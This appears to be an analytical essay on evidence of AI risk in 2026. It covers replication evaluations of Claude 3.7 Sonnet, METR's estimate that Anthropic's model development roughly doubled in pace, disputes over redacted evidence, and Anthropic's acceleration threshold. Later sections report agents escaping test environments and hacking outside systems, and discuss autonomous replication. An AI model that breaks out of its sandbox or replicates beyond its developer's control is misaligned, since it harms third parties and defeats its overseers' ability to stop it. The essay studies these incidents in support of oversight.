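The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts will meet it if the attempts are independent. Allowing ten attempts may be realistic for renting a server, where a failure does little harm, but less so for a theft, where the first mistake could set off an alarm.

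A model that can do most parts of replication can still fail, because it needs all of them. But a person could pass an identity check for the model, and Black and colleagues thought the full ability might soon emerge with human help or progress in the weak areas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, compared with a working week for the best models of November 2026, so its failures in 2025 are poor evidence of current models' limits.

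## What AI companies and incidents show

Testing whether a model can complete long research tasks does not measure how much faster a company now improves its models. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's review, holding some 15 interviews and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR never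 asked to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other defensible assumptions, for instance about how task difficulty is distributed, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included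 other developers' models. One explanation METR offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look too steep.

METR did not rely mainly on this index. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only the weaker part of the argument. METR may well have had good reasons to be more confident than the public numbers would justify, but readers can't verify them.

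METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace has doubled and the 80% is right, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

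### Twice as fast, with people still in charge

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, as quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). However, Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

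For now, AI mostly helps people do more. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people skipped some experiments when testing a single idea took a day or two of work, and that they now test far more ideas. People still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly reported that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments.

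A large speed-up of the people involved can therefore produce a much smaller speed-up of the models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much algorithmic progress must speed up to produce a given speed-up of the models. She took no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. In her model, AI capability is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, algorithms must contribute three units to raise the total from two to four. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

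Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour. Doubling progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that roughly ten times the labour is needed.

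Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's figure is also weaker than it looks, because her result depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour counted for a third instead of half, the same algorithmic progress would take between eight and 27 times the labour.

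Barnes's first claim was that other dangers might follow quickly once AI substantially sped up AI research. That condition now seems to hold at one company, for tasks with clear answers. A danger that was a year away at the old pace would be nine months away at 1.3 times that pace, six months at twice and four months at three times. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model ideas also get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

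METR's estimate of the pace cannot show whether the other dangers follow quickly. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, so a substantial speed-up had not made catastrophe likely by then.

### A jump or a lasting change

Some of the apparent acceleration may be a single jump, which a company can make by moving to a larger model before going on improving at its old pace. Claude Mythos Preview was the first of a new and larger family of Anthropic models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts its gain over Claude Opus 4.6 on the Epoch index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from about 12 hours to 87.

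Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit this account, but argues that the unreleased ones do not. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, combined the two explanations and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched METR's data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised that figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

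That leaves a lasting acceleration of 50% or more, which is within METR's range. These accounts are hard to tell apart because there are few models and the error bars are large. METR excluded training compute as an explanation, but as dprkay reads it, METR may mean only that compute had not started to grow faster, which would still allow for an unusually large training run for Mythos. The difference matters for Barnes's claim because a steeper trend would shorten the time between later dangers, while a one-time jump would only bring them closer.

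### Shorter tasks in real work

Naam doubts the benchmarks themselves. He extrapolates METR's chart to predict the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, then compares this with the length the same models manage in real work at OpenAI and Google. The predictions are 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For the best models on 1 September, he extrapolates a task length of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, which would be about nine minutes.

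He cites a Google model card and OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*. He compares slightly different quantities, and the differences mostly make the gap look larger than it is.

Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch index, not from a METR measurement. The same kind of conversion gave Mythos Preview 87 hours in the spring. In November, METR measured the best models at about 40 hours, or a working week, at a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is usually between a fifth and a third of the 50% horizon, which would make it eight to 13 hours. That is 40 to 65 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, less than half of Naam's ratio.

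The gap is even smaller at a 50% success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. The 50% horizon is therefore probably near that range, and METR's figure of a working week is ten to 20 times as long. Real work seems to reduce reliability more than it reduces the length of task a model can sometimes manage.

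The two measures of task time may also differ, because a company's researchers know their own code and the people METR times do not. And a researcher may give an agent a task that nobody could complete, a problem Naam's critics have raised. They have also objected that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead.

A gap of ten times or more is still large, and Naam is right that a working week in METR's measurements is not equivalent to a week of ordinary research. OpenAI's documents support him. In September the company announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But two months later its agents were failing at more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon.

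This does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. Agents that finish half of such tasks can save a lot of time if checking their work is quick. Naam's evidence is a better argument against rapid compounding, especially his observation that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. An AI system building its successor alone would have to be reliable without a researcher to discard its failures.

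### Agents outside their test environments

Average success rates also don't show the rare run in which an agent does something nobody asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December when summarizing a Bloomberg report. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR did a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. dprkay also points to an OpenAI report on a 19 July breach of its own research infrastructure during evaluations called ExploitGym.

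By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such testing because the Act exempts research. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

The incidents are better evidence of real-world hacking ability than tests on a simulated network, because the agents attacked systems that nobody had built as targets for them. They also show that a company cannot assume its test environment will contain the agents. Both facts make Barnes's concern about autonomous agents more pressing.

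Escaping from a test falls far short of autonomous replication and adaptation. An agent can break into another company's server while its model still runs on its developer's chips, so the developer can stop it by shutting down the model. To replicate, the agent would have to get the model running, and keep it running, on computers the developer does not control.

### What outsiders may see and publish

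Barnes told Filan in 2024 that METR had very little ability to oversee AI companies, because nothing obliged the companies to give it access. She wanted outside evaluators to have a mandate for access, whether it came from the companies voluntarily, an industry standard or a law. The access would have to be good enough for a meaningful evaluation, and the evaluators would have to be free to disclose something about the results. She knew of no organisation in that position.

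METR's access improved in stages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk. For the acceleration study a year later, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

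In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

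This comes much closer to what Barnes wanted than the confidential pilots of 2023, but the right to publish is less useful when the company can remove the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His argument has some merit, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could bring the dangers closer everywhere. But it is also very convenient for the company, and a regulator could read the evidence without publishing it.

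### A red line with a number on it

Barnes expected warning signs to be ambiguous and red lines to be too vague to show what to do. But Anthropic's policy has a fairly precise line. According to Cotra, the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

The acceleration proved hard to measure. METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which puts them on both sides of the doubling threshold. METR also compared the recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline. A doubling by METR's measure could be somewhat less than a doubling by Anthropic's.

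Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

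Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar problem. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, which is what METR found at Anthropic that autumn. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence reassured it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

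The escapes from test environments are closer to the suspicious behaviour Barnes had in mind in 2024. If an agent breaks into the wrong system during a hacking test, it may have ignored a limit it understood, or pursued its assigned goal without recognising where the test ended. A developer would need to know which happened before deciding whether to retrain the model, repair the test environment or stop.

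Barnes was right that the signs would be hard to read. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and that same week Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. Barnes was less right that the thresholds would be vague, at least in this case, because Anthropic had written down a number in advance.
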